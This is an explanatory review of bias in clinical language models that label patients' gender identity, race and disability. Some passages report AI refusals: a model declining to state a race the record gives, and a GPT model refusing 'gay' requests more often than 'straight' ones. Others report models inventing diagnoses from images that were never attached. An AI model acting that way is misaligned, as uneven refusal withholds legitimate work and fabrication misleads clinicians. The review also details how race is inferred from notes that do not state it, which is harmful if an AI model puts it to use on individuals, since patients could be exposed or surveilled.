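Much of the error gap came from misgendering, which a model can detect only by identifying the patient's correct pronouns. When the team excluded misgendering, the gap in BERT's false-positive rate fell from 43 to 15 percentage points.

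### Setting a separate threshold for each group

Each of these models gives a note a score between 0 and 1, and the program flags the note if the score is above a threshold, usually 0.5. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but more misses. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined equalized odds and proposed reaching it by giving each group its own threshold after training. Simply hiding the group from the model does not work, they argue, because other details in the data give it away. In an invented example, a model tends to score gender-expansive patients' notes too high:

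| Notes about | Threshold | Stigmatizing notes missed | Neutral notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-expansive patients | 0.5 | 10% | 30% |
| Gender-expansive patients | 0.7 | 20% | 10% |
| Other patients | 0.5 | 20% | 10% |

With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the model flags three times as many neutral notes in the gender-expansive group. Raising that group's threshold to 0.7 makes both error rates equal. The model then falsely flags 20 fewer of every 100 neutral notes in that group, but misses 10 more of every 100 stigmatizing notes.

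In the example, one threshold per group can equalize both error rates because the model distinguishes stigmatizing from neutral notes equally well in both groups. If it does this less well in one group, a single threshold per group can equalize one error rate but usually not both. Hardt and colleagues show that choosing at random between two thresholds can still equalize both, but the model then performs no better for any group than for the one it classifies least accurately.

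Equal error rates also don't give equal precision. If 62.3% of gender-expansive patients' notes and 25.5% of other patients' notes were stigmatizing, as in the Boston data, the adjusted model in the example would have a precision of 93% for the first group and 73% for the second. A reviewer should therefore trust its flags less in the second group.

Xue and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds on the training notes, looking for the smallest gap in the false-positive rate that kept overall performance strong. They prioritized false positives because they intend the model for auditing notes, where it could flag one group's records disproportionately. For the most accurate model, they report that the gap in the false-positive rate fell from 15.8 to 6.7 percentage points and the gap in recall fell from 7.2 points to almost zero. The model classified 126 of 151 notes correctly, compared with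 125 before. BERT and ClinicalBERT did lose accuracy. Choosing BERT's thresholds for accuracy alone raised its accuracy from 77.5% to 80.1% but widened the gap in recall from 17 to 31 points.

The figures for the most accurate model cannot all be right. At that accuracy, a gap of 6.7 points is possible only if the model wrongly flagged 5 of the 27 neutral notes about gender-expansive patients, down from 7, and 7 of the 59 about other patients, up from 6. The threshold must then have risen for the first group and fallen for the second. Those changes could not have raised recall for the first group or lowered it for the second, so the gap in recall could not have shrunk. The published numbers may come from different runs of the model.

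With misgendering excluded, the most accurate model had little left to correct. The reported change amounts to one fewer false positive and one more false negative in each group. Xue and colleagues also warn that thresholds chosen on the training notes may not suit new notes. Researchers have also tried recalibration, a related remedy, on models that label opioid and alcohol misuse.

### Knowing the patient's group

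A program can apply separate thresholds only if it is given each patient's group along with the note. Xue and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call their method a proof of concept, since hospitals often have no reliable record of gender identity for these patients. A hospital could first identify them with another program, but the ordinary threshold would still apply to anyone that program missed. Diagnosis codes found only 34% of the transgender and gender-diverse veterans. In the invented example, a method that found the same share of gender-expansive patients would lower their false-positive rate from 30% to about 23%, instead of to 10%.

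When a person's group is not given, the method in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) trains a second model to predict it and uses the prediction when adjusting the labels. But *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) explains that the original equalized odds method assumes everyone's true group is known. Thresholds based on a predicted group may therefore not equalize the error rates.

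A simpler approach may work for stigmatizing language. Xue and colleagues assigned notes to the gender-expansive group based on their text, and their keyword search was right about 366 of 377 candidates. A program could therefore apply the higher threshold to any note that contains one of those keywords, without storing a label for the patient. This would not help patients whose notes reveal their identity in other words.

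Predicting patients' gender identity to treat them fairly also creates information that may put them at risk. Gronsbell and colleagues warn that such programs could be used for surveillance where governments criminalise gender-affirming care or seek access to transgender patients' records. Hua and colleagues excluded patients who chose not to disclose their sex or gender in the record. If a hospital respected that choice when setting thresholds, those patients would still have the higher false-positive rate.

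Better training avoids the problem because the model does not need the group as an input when it processes a note. The three stages of training before threshold adjustment halved Longformer's gap in the false-positive rate, from 32 to 16 points, and raised its accuracy from 73% to 83%.

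## Race and ethnicity stated in clinical notes

Clinicians sometimes state a patient's race in a standard phrase at the top of a note, such as "42 yo AA female", where AA stands for African American. A program can find such phrases more easily than the many ways of saying that a patient is gay or transgender. It is harder to decide whether other details, such as a request for a Spanish interpreter, count as evidence of race or ethnicity.

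### Direct and indirect evidence

*C-REACT* (Bear Don't Walk, Pichon and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset that separates explicit statements of race and ethnicity from weaker clues. It contains 17,281 sentences about 12,000 patients who were treated in intensive care between 2001 and 2012. The sentences come from discharge summaries in MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database that Xue and colleagues used.

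The team began with 794,841 sentences that were likely to describe a patient, because they contained words such as "male" or came under headings such as "Social History". From these they sampled mostly sentences with words such as "Black", "Latino" or "Spanish", and some without them. About 28% of the sentences in C-REACT contain evidence of race or ethnicity. That is probably a much larger share than in ordinary notes, so a model's precision is likely to be higher on C-REACT than on a whole hospital's records.

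Four annotators without clinical training marked the exact words that might indicate race or ethnicity, and sorted them into four categories:

| Kind of evidence | What the annotators marked | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Race, in the terms of the US census | "Pt is 42 yo AA female" |
| Direct | Ethnicity, in the terms of the US census | "Pt's mother is Latina" |
| Indirect | Country of origin or ancestry | "Pt is a 23 yo Korean female" |
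| Indirect | Language | "Pt required a Spanish interpreter" |

The line between direct and indirect evidence is partly a matter of convention. "Korean" counts as indirect evidence because it names a country, although most readers would confidently label the patient Asian. "Pt's mother is Latina" counts as direct evidence even though it describes someone else. The London team treated remarks about a relative's sexuality as irrelevant, but a mother's ethnicity is some evidence of her child's, even if the child may identify differently.

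Researchers who disagree with these choices can change the labels. For example, someone who thinks that speaking Spanish is too weak a reason to call a patient Hispanic can find every sentence where language is the only evidence and relabel it.

### How far the clinicians agreed

Ten clinicians then labelled the sentences without using the first group's marks. They chose from the US federal categories of the time, which had five races and treated Hispanic or Latino as an ethnicity separate from race. They could also answer that a sentence gave no information or described a group outside these categories.

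All ten clinicians read the same 5,834 sentences, including the 4,834 in which the first annotators had marked evidence. The majority decided each label. Bear Don't Walk and colleagues measured how well each clinician agreed with the majority view of the other nine using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when the two always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Agreement was moderate to almost perfect for the Black, Asian, white and Latino categories. In every category with at least 300 sentences, all ten clinicians had a kappa above 0.6, and half had one above 0.8. They generally agreed less on whether a patient was non-Latino and on whether a sentence gave any information about ethnicity, possibly because they interpreted phrases like "42 yo AA female" differently. One clinician might infer that a Black patient is not Latino, while another might answer that the sentence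 gives no information about ethnicity.

Only one clinician read each of the other 11,447 sentences, almost none of which contained anything that the first annotators had marked. Clinicians still assigned a race or ethnicity to some of them, including sentences about food, occupation, immigration status and wars. Bear Don't Walk and colleagues do not regard these topics as evidence of race or ethnicity, but they kept the labels for other researchers to use or discard. A model trained on those labels could learn to guess a patient's race from their job or diet. Researchers can avoid this by discarding any label in a sentence where the first annotators marked nothing.

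The labels also depend on what the original clinician wrote, which the team cannot guarantee came from the patient. Even a model that reads every note correctly and scores perfectly on C-REACT may therefore repeat clinicians' mistakes about patients' race or ethnicity.

### How much a patient's language reveals

Grabinski, Kader and colleagues (2025), in *Decreasing missingness in race and ethnicity data by inclusion of preferred language*, tested preferred language as evidence of patients' race or ethnicity at three emergency departments in New York City. They used the newer federal categories, which include Middle Eastern and North African. They predicted a category for each language, then checked how many of its speakers with a recorded race or ethnicity had chosen that category.

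| Preferred language | Predicted category | Speakers who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Cantonese | Asian | 100% |
| Spanish | Hispanic or Latino | 99.1% |
| Russian | White | 96.4% |
| Urdu | Asian | 84.4% |
| Arabic | Middle Eastern or North African | 75.9% |
| Turkish | Middle Eastern or North African | 63.0% |
| Uzbek | Asian | 13.9% |

The team then used patients' languages to fill in missing entries, leaving out Turkish and Uzbek because the predictions were too unreliable. No race or ethnicity was recorded for 544 Arabic speakers and 895 Spanish speakers. If the percentages in the table also hold for these patients, the method gives the wrong category to about 131 of the Arabic speakers and 8 of the Spanish speakers. Some of the mismatch for Arabic may come from the form, because federal standards counted Middle Eastern people as White until 2024 and patients may not have been used to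 the new option.

Language also fails to identify most members of the groups it predicts well. Only 43% of the Hispanic patients preferred Spanish, calculated from the study's counts. A model that relied on language would miss the other 57%, most of whom presumably preferred English. If researchers used that model to study how well doctors communicate with Hispanic patients, their sample would consist mainly of the patients most likely to need an interpreter, and they would probably overestimate communication problems. Language is almost useless for identifying Black patients. The only language the team used to predict this category was Haitian Creole, which accounted for 139 of 28,840 Black patients.

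Grabinski and colleagues recommend the method for population statistics but advise against using it for individual patients. It reduced the share of patients with missing data only slightly, from 9.7% to 8.6%. About 80% of the patients with missing data preferred English, and the team did not use a preference for English to predict any category.

### Checking which words a model relies on

A model may assign the correct label by relying on words that are not evidence for it. In 2023, the C-REACT group audited models trained to identify race and ethnicity in clinical text. The group compared the words that influenced each model's labels with the words that annotators had marked as evidence.

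Researchers can measure a word's importance in several ways. The simplest is to delete the word and see how far the model's score for the label falls. In this invented example, a model reads "42 yo AA female, noncompliant with meds" and gives the label "Black" a score of 0.95:

| Word deleted | New score | Fall in score | Marked as evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.55 | 0.40 | Yes |
| noncompliant | 0.65 | 0.30 | No |
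| female | 0.93 | 0.02 | No |
| meds | 0.94 | 0.01 | No |

The two words most important to the model's label are "AA" and "noncompliant". Only "AA" is evidence of race, so only one of the two matches the annotators' marks. An ordinary accuracy test would miss the problem because the label is correct. But the model may wrongly label another patient Black if that patient's note contains "noncompliant" and says nothing about race.

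The group found that its models appeared to perform well but had learned associations that could cause harm if not addressed. Earlier research had shown that clinicians use negative language more often about some racial and ethnic groups than others. More recently, *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* found higher odds of stigmatizing language in Black patients' notes than in White patients' notes. A model that learns from such notes can come to label a patient Black because the notes contain stigmatizing words.

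These associations may not carry over to another hospital. Cobert (2024) measured how closely the contexts of racial words matched those of stigmatizing words in intensive care notes from San Francisco and from the Boston hospital that supplied the C-REACT sentences. The similarity varied with time and place. A model trained on Boston notes from 2001 to 2012 could therefore make new mistakes in San Francisco, and testing it on more Boston notes would not reveal them.

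Measures of word importance can also be misleading. If a sentence contains both "AA" and "African American", deleting either one may barely change the model's score, because the other remains. Both would then look unimportant, although together they determine the label. Different ways of measuring importance can also rank the same words differently.

The overlap score doesn't distinguish harmless words from harmful ones. A model that gives some weight to "female" because it often follows "AA" loses as much overlap as one that gives the same weight to "noncompliant". Someone has to read the unmarked words to see which associations matter.

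A more direct test is to run the model on sentences that contain no evidence of race and count how often it assigns one anyway. C-REACT has more than 12,000 such sentences. Counting the false positives for each label would show whether the model wrongly assigns "Black" more often than "white", for example, and reading them would show which words prompted the errors.

### Whose race clinicians write down

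Uneven recording also distorts race labels. *Variation in Mentions of Race and Ethnicity in Notes in Intensive Care* (Cobert, Espejo and colleagues, 2024) covers 292,457 notes on 5,573 adults in six intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco. The patients had reported their own race or ethnicity, so the researchers knew it even when the notes didn't mention it. Clinicians mentioned race or ethnicity in the notes of 20.8% of Black patients and 4.4% of Asian patients.

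Suppose that every mention is correct and a labelling model reads all of them perfectly. The table shows whom it would label:

| Self-reported group | Patients | Share of all patients | Race or ethnicity mentioned | Patients labelled | Share of labelled patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 491 | 8.8% | 20.8% | 102 | 19% |
| Latinx | 860 | 15.4% | 10.9% | 94 | 18% |
| White | 3,225 | 57.9% | 9.1% | 293 | 55% |
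| Asian | 997 | 17.9% | 4.4% | 44 | 8% |
| Total | 5,573 | 100% | 9.6% | 533 | 100% |

The units treated about twice as many Asian patients as Black patients, but the labels would show more than twice as many Black patients as Asian patients. The model would satisfy equalized odds if annotators had taken the reference labels from the same notes, but measured against the patients' own answers, it would miss 79.2% of Black patients and 95.6% of Asian patients.

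A hospital that knew the true proportions could give each labelled Asian patient more weight in its statistics and each labelled Black patient less. But 44 patients would then represent 997, and they may not be typical of the rest.

Balderston, Gertz and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Documentation of Race in the First Line of the History*, suggest that patients whose race is mentioned differ from the others. They reviewed the admission notes of 1,200 patients admitted to a Virginia hospital, 200 for each of six diagnoses. The first line of the history gave the patient's race for 33.1% of Black patients and 16.4% of White patients, as classified by registration clerks.

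Whether clinicians mentioned race also depended on the diagnosis and on who wrote the note. The trauma surgeons who treated people injured in vehicle collisions rarely mentioned it. Senior doctors were more likely to mention it than doctors in training, and Black clinicians were less likely to than White clinicians. If researchers used these notes to find Black patients, they would find few of those injured in collisions. Weighting each racial group to its true size would not correct this, because collision patients would still be underrepresented among the Black patients found.

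Both studies also report odds ratios adjusted for differences between the patients, the clinicians and, in San Francisco, the notes. After adjustment, the odds of a mention were 2.05 times as high for Black patients as for White patients in San Francisco and 1.57 times as high in Virginia. The ratios calculated from the raw percentages are 2.6 and 2.5. The adjusted figures are better for judging whether clinicians write differently about similar patients, but the raw figures matter more for judging the labels, because a labelling model finds mentions regardless of the reason for them.

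Balderston and colleagues suggest that clinicians could stop mentioning race in the first line. This might reduce bias in care, but it would also remove much of the text that labelling models rely on. If doctors in training keep their habit of mentioning race less often, recent notes may already contain fewer mentions of race than older ones. A hospital would then need to ask patients about their race directly, which would also give it more reliable data.

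### Patients whose race appears only in the notes

Despite these problems, notes can reveal a patient's race or ethnicity when the structured fields do not. *Underserved populations with missing race ethnicity data differ significantly* (Sholle, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2019) used keyword rules to search the notes of 16,665 patients at a primary care practice. The rules found 948 Black patients whom the structured fields had not identified as Black, an increase of 26%, and 665 more Hispanic patients, an increase of 20%.

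These patients were older and had more illnesses than the Black and Hispanic patients identified in the structured fields. They were also more likely to be male and less likely to have commercial insurance. A study based only on the structured fields would therefore make Black and Hispanic patients look healthier and better insured than they are, and could underestimate health inequalities.

The differences may be smaller than they appear. Sholle and colleagues compared patients identified only by the rules with patients identified only by the structured fields. Everyone in the first group had at least one note that mentioned their race or ethnicity, while the rules found no such mention for anyone in the second. Older and sicker patients see doctors more often and accumulate more notes, so they have more chances of being in the first group. The comparison would probably show some difference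 in age and illness even if the gaps in the structured fields were random. It also leaves out patients whose race appears in neither the notes nor the structured fields.

Some of the additional labels are probably wrong. The same institution, Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, tested the rules on 400 manually reviewed notes and found a precision of 0.885 and a recall of 0.939 for Black patients. At that precision, about 109 of the 948 additional patients labeled Black would not be Black.

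In *A Method to Improve Availability and Quality of Patient Race Data*, Cusick, Sholle and colleagues (2020) then used the rules across the whole institution, where about half of the patients had no usable race on file. They combined the results with hospital records, billing data and forms from genetic counselling. Together these sources added a race for 142,013 patients and raised the share of patients with a usable race from 51% to 55%. The notes were the least complete source, supplying a race for only 7% of patients.

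Where the main record already contained a race, the race that the rules found in the notes matched it for 81% of patients, compared with 97% for billing records and 98% for the hospital record. Across all sources, agreement was highest for White patients, at 90% or more, and much lower for American Indian, Alaska Native and Pacific Islander patients. These figures do not show which source was right, because the researchers did not have patients' own answers to compare with.

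Cusick and colleagues describe the added values as unbiased, partly because a statistical test found no significant difference between the racial mix before and after the additions (p = 0.99). That result is not credible. White patients made up 49% of those with a race on file before the additions, but 58% of those added. With 142,013 additions, chance cannot explain this difference. The researchers may have run the test on percentages instead of patient counts.

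The method also assigned a race to patients who had declined to give one. The researchers left "declined" in the clinical record but added a race from another source to the research data. They defend this as "democratizing access" to information the institution already held. But a patient who declines to state their race could reasonably expect researchers not to take it from a doctor's note.

Gaps in race data also make labelling models harder to check. Wang and colleagues compared a model's labels with a confidential patient survey, but could not analyse Hispanic or Asian patients separately because the hospital had recorded these groups too sparsely and inconsistently. The study therefore could not show whether the model made more mistakes for these patients.

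### Training models to make errors more equal

Researchers can also try to reduce error gaps while training a model. Abulibdeh and Tu, who had earlier checked the summary sections of Ontario family-doctor records, tried this with other colleagues in a 2026 study. They trained several models to identify patients' race from clinical notes, and penalized some of them when error rates differed between racial groups.

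Most current language models, including BERT, process a record as one continuous stream of text. A model designed around the layered structure of notes was both more accurate and fairer, according to UHN's *Building Fairer AI for Health Care*, an article from the Toronto hospital network where Abulibdeh works. Some of the other models drifted towards giving everyone the largest group's label, according to *Why fairness in clinical language models is an alignment problem*, an account of the study by one of its researchers. A model that gave everyone that label would have a false-negative rate of zero for the largest group and 100% for every other group.

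The penalty substantially narrowed the gaps for some models, particularly those with the largest initial gaps, but it made others unstable or less accurate. Differences also remained between smaller groups defined by race, sex and age combined. The researchers found that the size of each racial group in the training data did not fully explain the gaps, which also followed differences in how clinicians wrote about patients.

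A penalty cannot supply information that clinicians left out. To miss equal shares of Black and Asian patients, a model that labelled only patients whose race was stated in the San Francisco notes would have to ignore the statements about 80 of the 102 Black patients it would otherwise find, which would help neither group. The alternative is to guess the race of more Asian patients from other details. *Write It Like You See It* (2022) found that models can make such guesses even when researchers remove every mention of race, because notes about different groups also differ in content and wording.

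## Race guessed from notes that do not state it

For *Write It Like You See It*, Hammaad Adam and colleagues collected 4.2 million nursing notes on 57,839 patients who self-identified as Black or White. About half of the patients came from the Boston hospital that supplied the C-REACT sentences, and the rest from Columbia University Medical Center in New York. The team deleted the words "African-American", "African", "Black", "Creole", "Caucasian" and "White". In the New York notes they also deleted neighbourhoods, area codes and hospitals that hinted at race. They then trained several models to predict each patient's race from the remaining text.

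The best model, which combined two simple methods that count words, had an AUC of 0.83 on the Boston notes and 0.78 on the New York notes. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score for being Black than it gives a randomly chosen White patient, so random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The model's AUC stayed above 0.7 for every illness and hospital unit that the team examined separately.

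### The words that carried the signal

The most predictive words included these:

| Kind of cue | Pointed to a Black patient | Pointed to a White patient |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | sickle, hypertension, asthma, obese | hypothyroidism, anxiety |
| Skin | mongolian (a type of birthmark) | reddened, pale, bruising |
| Religion, language and family | baptist, bible | russian, hebrew, kosher, husband |

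Some of these words come close to stating the patient's background. C-REACT, for example, would count "Russian" as indirect evidence. But when the team removed the 25 most predictive words for each race from the Boston notes, the AUC fell only to 0.73.

Some cues to a patient's race reflect real differences in disease, such as sickle cell disease, which is more common in Black patients. Bruising and redness are cues that a patient is White, but they should not be more common in White patients. Adam and colleagues suggest that nurses may be missing these signs on darker skin. Other cues reflect how staff saw the patient or family. In New York, "demanding" appeared in the notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients. In one example from Boston, a language model changed its prediction from Black to White when researchers added a remark that the patient's mother was "loving and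 caring".

Clinicians' attitudes probably explain only a small part of the models' accuracy. Mary Catherine Beach and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University searched 13 million notes for words that cast doubt on patients, such as "claims" and "insists". Clinicians used these words more often about Black patients, according to Medical Economics' *Study clinicians more often question credibility of Black patients in medical notes*. But HealthDay's *EHR notes reveal potential racial bias in doctors perception of patient credibility* (2025) reports that only 0.82% of the notes contained them. Such words can decide the label for an individual patient, but most records don't include them.

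Rewriting the notes would not remove the clues to race either. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), a simple word-based program could predict race better than chance from clinical summaries written by a language model, although few of them mentioned race. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs?* that models could learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

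### Physicians and the same notes

Adam and colleagues also showed ten of the redacted Boston notes to 42 physicians. The physicians identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time, and called about three-quarters of their answers complete guesses. They were correct for 70% of the White patients and 37% of the Black patients, mainly because they tended to answer "White".

The team concludes that models can detect race where human experts cannot, but the comparison is not entirely fair. The team chose four notes that a model had classified correctly, four that it had got wrong and two that it was unsure about, so the model would have scored about 50% on these ten notes. The physicians also saw single notes, while the best model had all of a patient's notes. Still, the experiment suggests that a clinician who checks a race label against one note often couldn't tell whether it is right.

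### Biased decisions learned from redacted notes

The team then simulated a biased treatment decision. They took 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults from the Boston data and randomly labeled half of them as having an invented condition. Among patients with the condition, they assigned an invented treatment more often to White patients. They trained a model on these decisions, using the redacted notes and whether each patient had the condition as inputs.

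The model recommended the treatment less often for Black patients, although it had no direct information about race. When the treatment gap in the training data was 10 percentage points, the gap in the model's recommendations was about 3 points. When the gap in the training data was 30 points, the gap in the recommendations was nearly 10. Because the treatment decisions attached to the real notes were simulated, the results show that this bias can occur but don't measure how often it does.

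A labelling model could learn bias from its reference labels in the same way. For instance, if annotators were quicker to label Black patients as uncooperative, the model could still learn part of that difference even if race were deleted from the notes.

### What guessing does to race labels

A model that must choose a racial category for every patient will guess when the record doesn't state one. At the accuracy reported in the Boston result, those guesses would be poor labels. An AUC of 0.83 is compatible with, for example, a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 25%. About 10% of the Boston patients were Black, so at those rates three of every four patients labelled Black would be White (a precision of 25%).

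Guesses can also create differences between groups that do not exist. In this invented example, asthma affects 10% of Black patients and 10% of White patients, but the model treats it as a sign that a patient is Black:

| Patients | Number | Labelled Black | Labelled White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, with asthma | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Black, without asthma | 900 | 630 | 270 |
| White, with asthma | 100 | 40 | 60 |
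| White, without asthma | 900 | 180 | 720 |
| Total | 2,000 | 940 | 1,060 |

Asthma appears in 130 of the 940 patients the model labelled Black (13.8%) and 70 of the 1,060 it labelled White (6.6%). A researcher using these labels would report that asthma is about twice as common among Black patients, when the model had used asthma to decide who was Black. Any study of an illness that the model uses as a cue for race would have this problem.

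### Asking large models to guess

Adam and colleagues trained their models to predict race, but general models can do it without such training. In *Unveiling Performance Challenges of Large Language Models in Low-Resource Healthcare*, Zhou, Di Eugenio and Cheng (2024) asked three such models to identify people's race from conversations. In two sets of conversations, people with schizophrenia, people with bipolar disorder and healthy volunteers acted out scenes with an interviewer. A third set consisted of text messages between patients and health coaches.

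| Model | Meeting a neighbour | Complaining to a landlord | Health coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.2% | 78.8% | Refused |
| Llama 3 | 59.6% | 61.7% | 40.0% |
| Claude 3 | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 33.3% |

GPT-4 and Llama 3 did better than chance on the acted scenes. Llama 3's result on the coaching messages may be due to chance, because that test set had only 60 conversations. The percentages don't show whether the models made more mistakes about Black speakers or about White speakers.

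Llama 3's explanations for its answers relied on stereotypes. They listed "ain't" and "gonna", short sentences and anger about a leaking pipe as signs that a speaker was African American. A sociolinguist whom Zhou and colleagues consulted pointed out that many English dialects share these linguistic features and that anyone might be angry about an unrepaired leak. The researchers had also asked participants to act out a confrontation with a landlord, so the anger was part of the exercise.

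These models are now several generations old, and they were given people's own words instead of clinicians' notes. A newer study, *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026), used clinical text, although its models also date from 2024. The study gave three small models C-REACT sentences that mentioned only a language or country. The models had to answer "White", "Black or African American" or "Asian", with no option for "not stated".

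| Model | White patients labelled Asian | White patients labelled Black | Share of 537 White patients mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 395 | 5 | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27 | 4 | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 16 | 4% |

Russian was the most common language among the White patients, so Llama presumably labelled many Russian speakers Asian. The three models together made only 19 mistakes about Black and Asian patients. The models were similar in size and were given the same sentences, yet one was wrong about most of the White patients, so the choice of model matters a lot. The results are weaker evidence of how often models guess unprompted, because the instructions required a guess. The reference labels were also inferences, which C-REACT's clinicians drew from the same indirect clues.

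A model can also guess race from names, which research databases usually remove but a hospital's own notes contain. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, tested six models, including the more recent Gemini 3 Flash, on voter files from Florida and North Carolina. The best result was 84.7% accuracy from names, compared with 68.2% for a standard method that combines surname and neighbourhood. The standard method often misclassified members of minorities in wealthier areas as White, and the language models did this less. None of these studies asked a current large model to label race from a health record that does not state it, so the rate of false guesses by such a model is unknown.

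### Refusals and missing labels

Claude 3 responded that it would "prefer not to speculate" about a participant's race. That is better than guessing when the record does not state race, but refusing to report an attribute that the record does state is an error.

Such refusals could affect some groups more than others, though the evidence comes from other tasks. In *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), researchers asked a GPT model to alter images of people to match a described identity. The model refused requests involving "gay" more often than those involving "straight", and requests involving Asian or Hispanic identities more often than those involving Black or White ones. It could also respond differently to the same request when asked again.

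*Hearsay* (2026) asked versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini to diagnose patients from medical images that the researchers had not attached. The models should have refused, but they sometimes invented a diagnosis. In six of nine combinations of model and image type, the refusal rate depended on how the prompt described the patient. The link was strongest for Claude with skin images, at 0.92 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association).

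Refusal rates also depend on the model. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) tested small models that were given a demographic persona and asked to classify text. Qwen 2.5 7B refused less than 0.11% of the time on every task, while Llama 3.2 3B refused 4.01% of the time when judging whether text was toxic. A hospital that replaced its labelling model could therefore see the number of missing labels change, even if its patients and notes stayed the same.

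The way refusals are handled can hide patients the model misses. Suppose a model correctly labels every note it accepts, but refuses 10% of the notes that say a patient is gay. If the program stores each refusal as "not gay", the false-negative rate is 10%. If an evaluator discards the refusals before scoring, the reported rate is zero, although the model missed the same patients.

Health records already mix up different kinds of missing information. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) treated dozens of entries in its dataset as race unknown or declined, including "patient declined", "not set", "unk" and "x". A labelling model should keep "not stated", "patient declined" and "model refused" separate, so that a hospital can run another model on the records the first model refused to label without overriding patients who declined.

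### Word associations in ClinicalBERT

The C-REACT group's audit looked for the words that had influenced a model's race labels. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) instead tested what a model associated with race before anyone trained it to label. The model was a version of BERT that had learned from the Boston hospital's notes.

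Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, inserted descriptions such as "black male" or "white female", and hid another word in each. One sentence became "The black male patient ___ not to unwrap." Soetan measured the probability the model gave to "requested" in the gap and compared it with the probability in the same sentence about a white male patient. Soetan then checked whether differences in the model's probabilities matched differences in how often the words appeared in notes about each group.

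Soetan reports 32 statistically significant associations, 21 of which (65.6%) ran in the opposite direction to those in the notes. For example, "requested" appeared 8.46 times per 10,000 words in Black patients' notes and 4.49 times in White patients' notes, but the model assigned it a lower probability for Black patients. Soetan concludes that most of the bias arises in the model rather than from its training data.

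The published results don't support such a firm conclusion. The detailed tables list only 17 significant associations. One compares White women with White men, and there are no separate word frequencies for those two groups. Of the other 16, 13 go in the opposite direction from the word frequencies in the notes.

The word frequencies also seem to come from very little text. Every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of about 4.76 per 10,000 words, which suggests a sample of roughly 2,100 words. The sample for Black patients appears to be about 13,000 words. "Agitated" appeared at a rate of 4.62 in Black patients' notes and 4.38 in White patients' notes, a difference of less than one occurrence in that sample. The audit counts this as a contradiction because it considers only the direction of the difference. Five of the 13 contradictions are based on differences this small.

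The result for "refused" is more convincing. The word was about twice as common in Black patients' notes as in White patients' notes, yet the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for White men. Counting words in the training notes may therefore be a poor way to predict a model's associations.

The audit shows how a stated race changes the other words that the model predicts. It doesn't measure labelling errors, because a model that guesses race has to predict it from the other words. Fine-tuning the model to label notes could also strengthen, weaken or reverse the associations.

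### An internal feature for Black patients

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, examined the internal activity of two versions of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates this activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable idea.

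Researchers ran Boston discharge summaries through two language models and looked for the features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or White. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. In both models, the best feature responded to phrases such as "African-American female", conditions more common among Black patients, and gunshot wounds. In the smaller model, it also responded to cocaine use and incarceration. On its own, this feature predicted race with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger.

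The researchers then increased the feature's activity while the models read 500 summaries of hospital stays. They asked the models to state each patient's race and judge whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of patients judged at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. In a published example, the smaller model at first answered that the note did not mention race, but after the change it described the patient as African American and at risk.

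The size of the effect is hard to interpret. The feature responds to gunshot wounds as well as race, so increasing it may have introduced the idea of violence directly rather than through race. Ahsan and Wallace also chose the strength of the intervention partly by how many "yes" answers it produced. A feature for White patients had little effect, but the two results are not directly comparable. The researchers took the White feature from a later stage of processing in each model, because the White features they found at the original stage also responded to phrases such as "white blood cell". In the larger model, they also used a different strength.

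None of the models' written explanations mentioned race. In the published example, the explanation cited stress, anxiety and medication. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model's explanation will include every influence on a label. But the researchers had added this influence from outside the note, and an explanation might be more likely to include a cue that is in the note, as Llama 3's did with "ain't".

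The experiment shows that one internal feature can make a model state a race that the note does not mention. It doesn't show that an ordinary note about cocaine use would activate the feature strongly enough to do the same. In a simpler test that comes closer to guessing race, Ahsan and Wallace asked the smaller model to invent a patient with a history of cocaine abuse and include the patient's race. Of the invented patients, 88% were Black, and turning the feature off reduced this to 46%. In more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk of a condition from notes, turning off race features made almost no difference.

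Hu and colleagues tried a similar intervention on actual race labels. They reversed the activity of a few internal units linked to explicit racial terms while the models reread sentences they had mislabelled. Qwen then labelled all of these sentences correctly, Llama about 80% and Mistral 75%. Stronger interventions made some models give invalid answers such as "Russian". The results cover only sentences the models had got wrong, so the same change might spoil correct labels.

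## Disability in clinical notes

Before a model can label patients as disabled, someone has to define disability. A note may give a diagnosis, describe what the patient cannot do, mention equipment such as a wheelchair, or record how the patient identifies. A patient may count as disabled by one of these criteria but not by another.

### Four definitions applied to one note

The following note is invented: "Woman, 58, multiple sclerosis. Walks 200 metres without aids, then has to rest. Uses a wheelchair at airports. Says she is not disabled."

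| Definition | Rule | Evidence in the note | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Has a condition that often causes disability | "multiple sclerosis" | Disabled |
| Functional limitation | Cannot walk without aids | "Walks 200 metres without aids" | Not disabled |
| Equipment | Uses a wheelchair | "wheelchair at airports" | Disabled |
| Own identification | Describes herself as disabled | "Says she is not disabled" | Not disabled |

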